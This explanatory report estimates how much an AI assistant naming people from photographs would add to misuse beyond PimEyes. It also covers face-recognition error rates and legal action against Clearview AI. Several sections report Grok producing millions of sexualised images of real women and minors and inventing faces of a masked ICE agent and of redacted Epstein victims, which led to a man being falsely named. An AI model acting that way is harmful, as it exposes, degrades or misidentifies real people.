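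OpenAI said in late September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. If one in 100,000 of them made one harmful attempt a week to identify somebody, and every attempt succeeded, there would be 12,000 misuses a week. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented. The assistant would add 1,200 of those misuses at a substitution rate of 90 per cent, and 10,800 at a rate of 10 per cent.

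| Invented rate of harmful attempts | Misuses a week | Added if s = 90% | Added if s = 50% | Added if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per million users | 1,200 | 120 | 600 | 1,080 |
| One per 100,000 users | 12,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 10,800 |
| One per 10,000 users | 120,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 | 108,000 |

Whether refusals prevent most misuses or hardly any depends on the substitution rate, the share of refused users who would turn to another tool instead. Nobody has measured this rate for faces. The number of victims also depends on how many people would try to misuse the assistant, which is just as uncertain.

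A single average substitution rate can mislead, because misusers differ in how much harm they do and how easily they would find another way. Suppose determined stalkers make 2,000 of the 12,000 attempts and would find another way nine times in ten, while idle users make the other 10,000 and would find one only one time in ten. The overall substitution rate is then about 23 per cent, and the assistant adds 200 misuses by stalkers and 9,000 by idle users. If a stalker's misuse does 50 times as much harm as an idle user's, the stalkers' 200 misuses do more harm in total than the idle users' 9,000. But an analyst who multiplied all 9,200 by the average harm of the original 12,000 would overstate the added harm more than fourfold, because the most dangerous people are also the most likely to have an alternative.

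The alternative also has to work. If nine in ten refused stalkers tried PimEyes and it identified the victim for six in ten of those, the substitution rate among stalkers would be 54 per cent.

### How many people each tool reaches

Most of the figures below come from The News in Data. The figure of one billion Gemini users comes from the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives it as a monthly count. The PimEyes estimate comes from a weak source, the AI tools directory *Best PimEyes Alternatives & Competitors 2026* (2026).

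| Tool | Size | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion users a week | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Gemini | 1 billion users a month | Google, October 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion users a month | Meta, May 2025 |
| Claude | 245 million users a month | Sensor Tower, May 2026 |
| Grok | 117 million users a month | SpaceX, March 2026 |
| PimEyes | 4.4 million visits a month | A tool directory, 2026 |

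The companies' own counts may be too high. The research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May, when Google claimed 900 million. Many people also use several assistants, so adding the figures would count them more than once.

PimEyes gets 4.4 million visits a month, or about a million a week. Even if each visit came from a different person, ChatGPT would still have roughly 1,200 times as many weekly users. Similarweb's *Top 10 pimeyes.com Competitors* (2026) ranked PimEyes about 8,200th among the world's websites in May, Lenso about 24,000th, and Eyematch, which had launched in March, about 89,000th. The average PimEyes visit lasted five minutes and covered nearly nine pages. In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, Gobronidze recalled that PimEyes had 86 subscribers in Germany in 2022, about one for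 every million inhabitants, and fewer than 15 in some other EU countries.

ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily cause 1,200 times as much misuse as PimEyes, because people go to PimEyes to search for a face, whereas most of ChatGPT's users would be writing emails or asking about a rash. If a tenth of PimEyes' weekly visits had a harmful purpose (another invented figure), ChatGPT would match that amount of misuse when one in 12,000 of its users misused it each week.

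Fewer people have an agent that could run a face search for them. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can browse websites on a remote computer and, with permission, sign in to a user's accounts. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has extended dots to its $20-a-month plan and has more than 100 million paying users across all plans. If dots would operate PimEyes, that ability would therefore be available to at most about a twelfth as many people as ChatGPT is, and those users might still have to pay PimEyes.

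### A ceiling on the substitution rate

PimEyes' traffic limits how high the substitution rate could be. ChatGPT already refuses to name people, so anyone who reacts to a refusal by going to PimEyes is doing so now. Let B be the number of misuses that people currently make each week with all other tools. The assistant could not replace more misuses than already happen, so:

s ≤ B / M

Malwarebytes put PimEyes' traffic in 2023 at 118,000 searches a day, or 826,000 a week. In the example with 12,000 misuses a week, a substitution rate of 90 per cent requires at least 10,800 misuses a week with other tools. If PimEyes were the only other tool, at least 1.3 per cent of its searches would have to be harmful, which is easy to believe. With 120,000 misuses, the share would have to be at least 13 per cent. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand misused it each week, the 1.2 million misuses would exceed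 all of PimEyes' searches, and the substitution rate could not be above 69 per cent even if every PimEyes search were harmful.

So the more misuse an assistant attracts, the harder it is to argue that most of it would have happened anyway. The ceiling on the substitution rate is uncertain because the search figure is three years old, and the ceiling would be higher if the figure included FaceCheck.ID, other services and older methods such as asking around. The true rate could also be far below the ceiling, since many people who now search on PimEyes might stay there.

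### How many people have a motive

Stalking surveys provide a rough check on the guess of one attempt per 100,000 users. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that about 3.4 million people aged 16 or over, 1.3 per cent of that population, were victims of stalking in 2019. If the same proportion of ChatGPT's weekly users were stalkers, there would be 15.6 million of them. The 12,000 weekly attempts come to 624,000 a year, so the invented rate would be right if one stalker in 25 made a single attempt each year and nobody else misused the tool.

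Both halves of that assumption are doubtful. Most victims know their stalker, and he usually knows their name. Many stalkers would therefore have no use for face identification, though some might want to identify a victim's new boyfriend from a photograph or find a woman who has changed her name. The survey covers repeated conduct that frightens or distresses the victim, so it would miss a man in a bar who looks a woman up once, or a group that wants to harass people at a demonstration. It also counts victims, some of whom may share a stalker. Americans may also differ from ChatGPT's users elsewhere.

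The owner of PimEyes has argued that people with such motives will always find a way. "If I am stalking someone I will do it with or without PimEyes," Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org, which implies a substitution rate of 100 per cent. But in the same interview he said that PimEyes had lost customers when it put its results behind a paywall and left out social media, and that these changes had made it "less attractive to some type of audience". He also thought stalkers would not pay €370 a month for its most expensive plan. If price and coverage put some stalkers off, the substitution rate is below 100 per cent.

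The customers who left may have gone elsewhere. The interviewer mentioned bots on the messaging app Telegram that offered to search for faces through PimEyes, and said that the main users of at least one were men trying to find and stalk women. Gobronidze replied that his company had recently taken down five such bots. Some misusers evidently look for other ways to search for faces, although the number of bots isn't a measure of how many people used them.

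### Grok and the "nudify" apps

The closest thing to a natural experiment involves sexual images. "Nudify" apps, which edit photos to make clothed people appear naked, existed for years before Grok began taking similar requests on the social network X in late December 2025. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) dates public debate about AI-made nudes of real people to 2017 and calls the events on X an escalation of an old practice. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

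On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report these counts in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation that used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder.

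The reporters then analysed 525,000 of the images, posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children as well as women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised. From this, CCDH estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised.

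In a separate count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 per cent, which is close to the newspaper's share.

None of these totals is a count of misuses. CCDH included swimwear and did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some evidence suggests that most requests were abusive. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher's sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

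There must also be far fewer victims than images, because users could ask for many versions of one picture. Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women.

The surge makes it hard to believe that people would have made nearly all of these images anyway. A substitution rate of 90 per cent would mean that, without Grok, people would have made 1.6 million similar images with other tools in nine days. That can't be ruled out, because people use nudify apps in private and nobody has a full count of the images they produce. But CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, probably gave the right explanation when he told the newspaper that earlier tools had lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and place inside a large platform.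 Musk's post may have mattered as much as the technology, because it showed millions of people what Grok could do.

On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. Many users therefore did not think a picture was worth paying for, at least on X. Some may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which still let people make sexual images in private. The charge prevented at most as many images as the fall on X, and may have prevented far fewer.

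### How far the comparison applies to faces

In both cases, specialist tools already existed, but people had to find them and often pay for them, whereas a general assistant offered something similar inside a product they already used. This shared feature matters most for judging how far use of an assistant would merely replace use of specialist tools. The Grok episode supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that easier tools had considerably increased the risk from such images.

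The comparison is weaker in other ways, and most of them suggest a smaller surge for faces. Grok posted its pictures in public, where they amused some users and humiliated the women pictured. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on what to ask for. Most people who look up a stranger do so alone, so others don't see the search and can't copy it. A surge would be more likely if an assistant named people in public replies under their photographs, as Grok's account could do. The TikTok account that identified strangers for its followers suggests that some people would watch.

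Grok users also needed only one photograph of the victim. A face search works only if its index includes another picture of her and a page gives her name, so some attempts would fail, and a user whose first two searches failed might not try a third. Repetition also inflates the image totals, because a man can ask for 20 pictures of the same woman but would need to find her name only once.

A sexual image that Grok posts harms the woman in it immediately, while identifying someone may cause no harm until somebody acts on the name. A million identifications made out of curiosity might therefore cause less harm than a million such images. But a violent man who uses a name to find a woman could do her far more harm than an image would.

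Some of the missing evidence on images may still be available. Companies that estimate web traffic could check whether visits to nudify sites fell in the first week of January 2026 and rose again after X introduced its charge. A large fall and then a recovery would mean that many of Grok's users had come from those sites. If traffic hardly changed, most of the images on X would probably not have been made otherwise, unless Musk's post had also sent new visitors to those sites.

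### Measuring substitution for faces

The same method would work for faces if a large company launched face identification in some countries and not in others. Researchers could compare searches on PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and Lenso in both groups of countries before and after the launch. If people made 12,000 searches for strangers a week with the assistant, and searches for strangers on the other services fell by 3,000 a week, the substitution rate would be about 25 per cent. The services would have to separate searches for strangers from customers' searches for themselves. News of the launch might bring PimEyes new customers, which would hide some of the substitution.

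Studying an assistant that had named faces and then stopped would be easier, but it could overestimate how many people would have used PimEyes if the assistant had never named faces. Someone who got used to looking people up with the assistant might switch to PimEyes when the assistant began to refuse, even though he would never have started without the assistant.

Without a launch, researchers could recruit people who agree to share their browsing records and see what they do after ChatGPT declines to name someone. This would be more realistic than giving volunteers a naming task, because participants would have their own reasons for asking. But harmful attempts may be too rare to study this way. At one harmful attempt a week per 100,000 users, a panel of 100,000 would produce about 52 a year, and the researchers would have to guess which attempts were harmful.

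At the same rate, OpenAI would see 12,000 such attempts a week. It could invite a random sample of the users it refused to say anonymously what they did next, and ask some of them to share their browsing records for the following week. Stalkers would be the least likely to agree, so the study would measure how often people turn to another service more accurately for curious users than for dangerous ones. Police records of how convicted stalkers identified their victims could fill part of that gap.

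## Wrong names and who bears them

In the formula for added harm, E is the harm from wrong names. Most of this harm falls on someone who looks like the person in the photograph, or who shares a name with the lookalike, and little falls on the user or the developer.

### Why a large gallery returns strangers

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a billion faces of other people returns about 1,000 wrong candidates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition software, reports results for one-to-one border checks at that rate, according to the software firm ROC (2025).

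For one-to-many searches, NIST uses the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) treats this rate as depending on both the size of the gallery and the threshold. If each of N comparisons goes wrong independently with probability f, then:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| False match rate | Wrong candidates among a billion faces | Searches with at least one |
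|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Practically all |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | Practically all |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

An operator can move down the table by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more correct matches. When results are ranked, the user can ignore the 1,000 wrong faces if the right woman comes first. But if she is missing from the gallery, the top result is the closest lookalike among a billion people. That person will usually resemble her more than the best lookalike from a small gallery would, so a larger gallery can also make errors more convincing.

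A careful person can still catch many of these errors. *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files* (Lee, 2026) describes how the investigative site Decoherence Media named people in pictures that the US Justice Department had released about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lee used Amazon's face recognition software with a similarity threshold of 99 per cent. He compared each face with a reference picture, such as one from a news article, and also used emails and social media. The site then checked the names by hand. Epstein's well-defined social circles made the work easier, but someone trying to identify the man on the train would have no such circle to start from.

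### What the best systems achieve

The leading software has a false match rate far below one in a million. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, at an FPIR of one in a thousand. If NIST ran that test on a gallery of 12 million people, the result implies a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. At that rate, about 8 per cent of searches for someone missing from a gallery of a billion would return a wrong face.

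Accuracy is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, says it came first in NIST's latest search of 12 million mugshots, published in August. It also says it made over 40 per cent fewer errors with visa and border pictures than its 2025 entry. But police take mugshots from the front and in good light, so a snapshot taken across a railway carriage would produce more errors.

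PimEyes advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy" in one place on its home page and 98 per cent in another, and doesn't define accuracy beside either figure. The 99.5 per cent may mean that the site nearly always finds people who are in its index, but even then a customer couldn't tell from it what happens when the person isn't in the index. It can't mean that 99.5 per cent of comparisons are correct, because a search of the 10 billion images PimEyes claims to cover would then return about 50 million wrong ones.

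### One name in a sentence

Suppose the woman on the train is not in the gallery, and the three closest faces score 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59. A results page would show the man three women with different names and jobs, one of them perhaps ten years too old, and he might reasonably conclude that none of them was her. An assistant that took only the top result could tell him that she was probably a dental nurse from York, without showing him the other candidates, the nearly equal scores or the photograph behind the answer.

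Police face searches usually rely on a person to review the results. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that in NIST's investigation tests, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, with no threshold, for a human expert to review. If the person is not in the gallery, the expert has to reject every candidate. An assistant that gives one name has to reject the wrong candidates itself. The agents that Wen and Li tested on a similar task with text did this poorly. When they missed the right name, they usually gave a wrong one.

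A developer could have the assistant show its sources, or say it found nobody whenever the best score was low. Showing the sources would make errors easier to notice, but it would also give the user links to several women who had nothing to do with his question.

### The Steve Grove case

On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in bystanders' videos, so users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it produced pictures of a man in the same uniform without a mask. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that by late that evening one of the pictures was circulating with the name Steve Grove.

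Journalists identified the agent as Jonathan Ross without using his face. The homeland security secretary had mentioned that a driver dragged the same officer with a car the previous June, and Fortune's *ICE shooter in Minneapolis identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026) explains that court records from that case named him.

At least two men called Grove were attacked online. One publishes the Minnesota Star Tribune. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals*, quotes a post proposing to "find his address and whole history" and reports that thousands more followed. Some people accused his newspaper of a cover-up and called for a boycott, even though it had named Ross. The other, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He and his family received threats. According to Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims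 about ICE agent*, he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

It is unclear how the name became attached to the picture, according to NPR and Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026). The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that users had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search. Tuquero noticed that the gun shop owner resembled the man in the fake pictures, which fits DiResta's explanation. A search may have led to the gun shop owner's photograph, and users may then have looked for a Steve Grove in Minnesota and found the publisher. If so, the publisher was attacked because of his name, not his face.

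Nobody has shown that Grok supplied the name, so a rule against naming people might not have prevented any of this. Grok gave users a face to search for. Without that face, they would have had to search with the masked picture and might have found nobody.

### How well mask removal works

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, tested whether such pictures resemble the person behind the mask. They started with portraits of 400 people, half of them women and a quarter from each of four racial groups, and removed the lower half of each face. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore all 400 faces and Grok to restore 80. They computed a template of each restored and original face with ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system, and compared the two templates by cosine similarity.

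Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people scored 0.04. The restored faces fell in between, averaging 0.52 for Gemini, 0.51 for Grok and 0.34 for ChatGPT. Each restored face kept the pose and lighting of the original, which may have raised its score. On the other hand, a real mask hides less than a missing half, because it follows the shape of the face.

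Cooper and Farid dealt with both problems in a second experiment. They found pictures of 91 US senators in pandemic masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The table shows how often ArcFace and a newer system, AdaFace, failed to match a senator's edited picture with the portrait.

| False match rate | Missed by ArcFace | Missed by AdaFace |
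|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in a million | 52.3% | 44.5% |

Both systems correctly matched almost all pairs of real photographs of the same person at each of these rates. The strictest thresholds are estimates, because 400 faces make fewer than 80,000 pairs, too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly.

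The pictures also varied between attempts. When ChatGPT removed one senator's mask 100 times, the results scored between 0.29 and 0.54 against the same portrait. Users who asked Grok to unmask the Minneapolis agent could have received many different faces, and each might have led them to a different man.

Cooper and Farid concluded that AI mask removal is not suitable for identifying people. Their figures support this for open search. At the strictest threshold, a search of a billion faces would return roughly 1,000 wrong people and would include the right one about half the time. The figures are less reassuring for a small gallery. A search of 20,000 staff portraits that included the masked man's would still find him about half the time and would rarely return a false match. That estimate may be too high for an unknown agent, because it is based on senators, whose faces are probably common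 in training data. Cooper and Farid also did not report how well the software matched the masked pictures themselves, so the eyes and forehead may account for some of the successful matches.

### Redacted faces in the Epstein files

Later the same month, the US Justice Department released more than 3 million pages about Epstein, with black boxes over the faces of many women and children. X users again turned to Grok. Landymore reports in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files* that Bellingcat found 31 requests to uncover faces between 30 January and 5 February, and that Grok produced images for 27 of them. One user asked it to unblur the face of the child in Epstein's arms and identify her. According to DW's *AI fakes distort claims on Epstein files* (2026), one post with such a request had more than 17.6 million views.

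A mask leaves the eyes visible, but a black box may leave only the hair and body, so an AI tool that fills in the face invents almost all of it. Bellingcat's research director, Giancarlo Fiorella, said in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026) that Grok was "making a guess" from other clues in the picture. Bellingcat judged some of the results believable and others comically bad.

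An invented face does not reveal who the victim was, but it might resemble a living woman who never met Epstein. Somebody who ran it through a face search could then publicly name her as a victim of sexual abuse. DW warned that the pictures create false leads but gave no example of anyone named because of one.

X could evidently prevent much of this. After Bellingcat contacted X, Grok did not answer 14 of 16 further requests. X never replied to Bellingcat, so its reasons are unknown.

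### Whether better accuracy would help

One could argue that errors limit harm. A stalker who gets a wrong name has not found his victim, and may stop asking after two or three failures. Because he has seen her, he can often tell from a profile picture that the assistant has named the wrong woman. On this view, an assistant that is usually wrong adds little to what PimEyes already offers him.

But errors also harm people whom a more accurate tool would not. The users who blamed Steve Grove had never seen the agent's face, so they could not check the answer against it. An honest user can do similar damage. A woman who asks about her date's photograph and is wrongly given the name of a convicted rapist may warn her friends about an innocent man. Accuracy differs between demographic groups, so the risk of being misidentified is probably higher for some people than for others.

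As accuracy improves, wrong names become a smaller concern, at least per search, and an assistant's usefulness to stalkers becomes the larger one. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests to name strangers and answers 20,000 correctly and 40,000 wrongly. A better version might answer 90,000 correctly and 5,000 wrongly. Far fewer innocent people would be accused, but more than four times as many strangers would be identified, so the first reading would no longer be reassuring.

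The number of wrong names could still rise if the improvement attracted more users. With ten times as many requests, the better version would give 50,000 wrong names, more than the poor one did. Each wrong name might also do more damage, because people more readily believe a tool that is usually right, and the person it misidentifies would find it harder to convince them that it was wrong.

Mask removal may not follow this pattern. Cooper and Farid argue that the task is hard because a picture of a masked man doesn't contain the hidden part of his face, not because the model is too weak. A better image generator would make the guess look more realistic but not necessarily more accurate, so users might have even less reason to doubt it.

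## Legal action against Clearview AI

An ordinary person can't buy a search from Clearview AI, so for most misusers the alternative to an assistant is PimEyes or a similar site. Clearview would matter more to the comparison if it had kept private customers such as Walmart or opened its index to the public. Since 2020, regulators, campaigners and private citizens on three continents have taken legal action against the company. Most wanted it to delete faces, but so far they have done more to limit who can search its index.

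### Why a public photograph can still be protected

Clearview argues that it needs nobody's consent to collect pictures that are already public. European regulators reply by distinguishing the photograph from the face template. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* explains that under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only once software extracts a template from it. Clearview would then need one of the law's exceptions, such as explicit consent. Posting a holiday picture doesn't mean a woman has agreed to let a company measure her face. Clearview could try to rely on the exception for data that a person has plainly made public herself, but the woman published only the picture, not the template.

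The Austrian data protection authority applied this reasoning on 10 May 2023, after a man found out that Clearview held his data. According to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), a summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, the authority also objected that Clearview stored the pictures permanently and used them for a completely different purpose from the original one. The authority added that Clearview would have lost even if templates were ordinary personal data, because the man's interest in privacy clearly outweighed the company's commercial interests.

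A regulator also needs authority over a company that has no office in its country. The GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, and the British version has the same rule for people in the UK. An index of faces does not obviously monitor anybody, and British judges have argued about this for years. The EU's AI Act has since banned building face databases by untargeted scraping.

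American law is much patchier. Most states have no equivalent of the Illinois law on face templates. Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI*, an opinion for a federal appeals court, that people who opposed a settlement with the company had not identified any statute that its current practices clearly violated. So Clearview may be able to lawfully keep a woman's picture in its index if she lives in Ohio, though keeping the same picture might be unlawful if she lived in Vienna.

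### The European fines

The European cases began in May 2021, when privacy groups filed complaints in several countries. Fortune (2021) reported that no single authority would naturally take the lead, because Clearview had no headquarters in the EU. The authority in Hamburg had already told the company to delete one person's data. Five national authorities then reached their own decisions.

| Country | Date | Fine | What Clearview had to do |
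|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete Italian data |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete Greek data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete French data |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one man's data |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations |

France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not shown it had complied, bringing the total to €95.7 million. The Dutch authority threatened penalties of up to €5.1 million on top of the €30.5 million fine.

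Clearview does not seem to have paid any of the fines. The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, said in October 2025 that the company had neither challenged nor followed the EU decisions, and that the authorities had found no way to enforce them. TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* also reported noyb's statement that the fines were unpaid. noyb is a party to the dispute, but Clearview did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

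The growth of the index also suggests that the orders did little. Clearview had over 30 billion images when Austria ruled in 2023 and more than 60 billion when noyb made its statement. These totals don't show how many Europeans are in the index, so Clearview could have deleted millions of French faces while adding more from elsewhere. But nothing suggests that it did, and the company has told a Canadian court that it cannot remove the people of one province from the index.

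The fines may have affected Clearview's customers more than its index. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect large fines themselves, and a Dutch police force cannot ignore that regulator as easily as a company in New York can. Deterring customers may be the main practical effect of the European decisions, though it is hard to measure because police forces seldom announce that they have decided not to buy a product. The woman's former partner could not have bought a search even before the decisions, so they made no difference to him.

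Austria's order was the narrowest. In IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*, the noyb lawyer Felix Mikolasch objected that the processing seemed to be illegal only if you complained about it. On that reading, each Austrian who wanted to leave the index would have to bring a separate case. noyb asked a court for a general ban. By its account, the judges suspended the proceedings in April 2024 to await a related EU ruling. In October 2024, noyb told them that a ban was necessary.

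In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. EU law lets member states create criminal penalties for some GDPR violations, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. A prosecutor can pursue individuals, whereas an ordinary GDPR fine on a company does not, and executives who travelled to Europe might risk arrest. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the chair of the Dutch authority had already said his staff would investigate whether they could fine Clearview's management personally.

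The Austrian complaint only asks prosecutors to act, although the site's headline described it as criminal charges. By December 2026, there were no public reports that prosecutors had opened an investigation or charged anyone. The complaint could still make it harder for Clearview's managers to travel to Europe, but they may find it easy to stay away, as the company has found it easy to do without European customers.

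### The British case

In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop obtaining UK residents' data and to delete what it had. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions.

In October 2023 the tribunal ruled that the commissioner had no jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a summary by a chambers whose barristers acted in the case, explains the reasoning. Clearview's processing was connected closely enough to people in the UK, but the company escaped the fine because it served foreign police and security agencies, whose work lay outside the law's subject matter. The American lawsuits had pushed Clearview away from private buyers and so, probably by accident, helped its defence in London.

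The commissioner appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the judges held that the exemption covers activities reserved to states, and that Clearview is a private company whatever its customers do with the results. They also doubted that every customer used the service only for state functions, since some were private organisations.

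The tribunal interpreted monitoring broadly. The judges compared Clearview with a security camera, which they said monitors people from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody watches the footage. Clearview's software keeps copying pictures of the same people from different times and places, along with details about them. Some pictures show people drinking, smoking, holding money or attending a sports match, which the judges called "behaviourally rich" information.

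The comparison fits some people better than others. If Clearview holds 200 pictures of a woman taken over ten years, a customer can learn a lot about her friends and habits, much as he could from a camera outside her house. If it holds only a portrait from her employer's website, it can identify her but has recorded almost nothing she did. But the judges were assessing the whole system, and a company that copies every face it finds cannot know in advance which people will appear in 200 pictures.

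ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the commissioner won on three of four grounds. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and deserved the fine. The lower tribunal has not yet ruled, because on 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal let Clearview appeal on jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal.

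That court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, set out three questions for the judges:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
2. If not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its customers?
3. If it does, is Clearview still exempt because those customers are foreign states?

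Rijo took this from Privacy International's written argument because Clearview's own was not public. Privacy International, a campaign group that supported the regulator in the case, argues that the appeal must fail if the answer to the first question is yes, because Clearview does not claim a state exemption for its own activities.

Clearview told the court that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It has an incentive to exaggerate the threat, and it has survived similar orders from Italy, Greece and France, apparently by ignoring them. But if the claim is true, the deletion order matters far more than the £7.5 million fine, and a British victory could do what the other European authorities have not managed, provided that somebody could enforce it in the United States. By December 2026, more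 than four years after the fine, there was no report of a British court ruling on whether Clearview had treated people's data unlawfully.

### The Illinois settlement and private buyers

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law. The two sides settled in May 2022. As Hamilton describes the settlement, Clearview may never again give private parties access to its database except in compliance with that law. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out.

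The exception is narrow because the Illinois law requires written consent from the people whose faces a company measures. An employer could get consent from 200 staff who use their faces to open a door, but nobody could get it from everyone in an index of 70 billion images. Clearview could therefore hardly sell open search to the public while obeying the settlement. Hamilton wrote that since the settlement "at the latest", Clearview's only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

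Clearview had already begun to drop private customers such as Walmart before the settlement. In May 2020, four months after the press exposed the company, it told a federal court in Illinois that it was cancelling the accounts of all customers without ties to government. The settlement turned that promise, made under the threat of lawsuits, into an order that a judge can enforce. This helps because Clearview's founder has since left and its new chief executives need to find revenue. If they decided to sell searches to landlords or dating apps, the ACLU could take the company back to court.

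Without the legal action, Clearview might well have tried a consumer product by now, particularly once PimEyes had shown that people would pay for one. The company was relaxed about its customers in 2019. It had sold to businesses when the law did not stop it, and the plaintiffs in the American class action allege that it once gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. It might still have concentrated on government, because police forces are good customers for a product that solves crimes and a retailer risks its reputation by scanning its shoppers.

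The man on the train never had a Clearview account, and the settlement made it unlikely that he would get one. This affects the estimate of what an assistant would add. If anybody could search Clearview's index for $30 a month, an assistant that named people from their Instagram pictures would offer little new. Because only officials and their contractors can search it, the assistant would fill a gap, though FaceCheck.ID and FaceSearch, which say they search social media, already fill part of it.

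The settlement had little effect on government buyers. It stopped Clearview from serving Illinois police for five years but allowed sales to agencies elsewhere, and the company has since won larger federal contracts. The settlement therefore did almost nothing for people who fear being identified by an immigration officer, though it preserved a protection that a woman afraid of her ex-husband might otherwise have lost.

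### A settlement paid in shares

Other Americans brought class actions, which a federal court in Chicago combined. But Clearview had too little money to compensate nearly everyone whose face was on the internet. A retired judge who mediated the settlement talks attested that the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars, let alone the hundreds of millions.

The lawyers agreed instead that the class would get a payment worth a 23 per cent stake in Clearview if the company went public or was bought. A court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake earlier, or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval, as long as he did so by 30 September 2027. At Clearview's January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million.

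Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If ten million people claimed, including one million in Illinois and two million in the other three states, each claimant in Illinois would get about $19 before lawyers' fees, each in the other three states about $10, and everyone else about $2.

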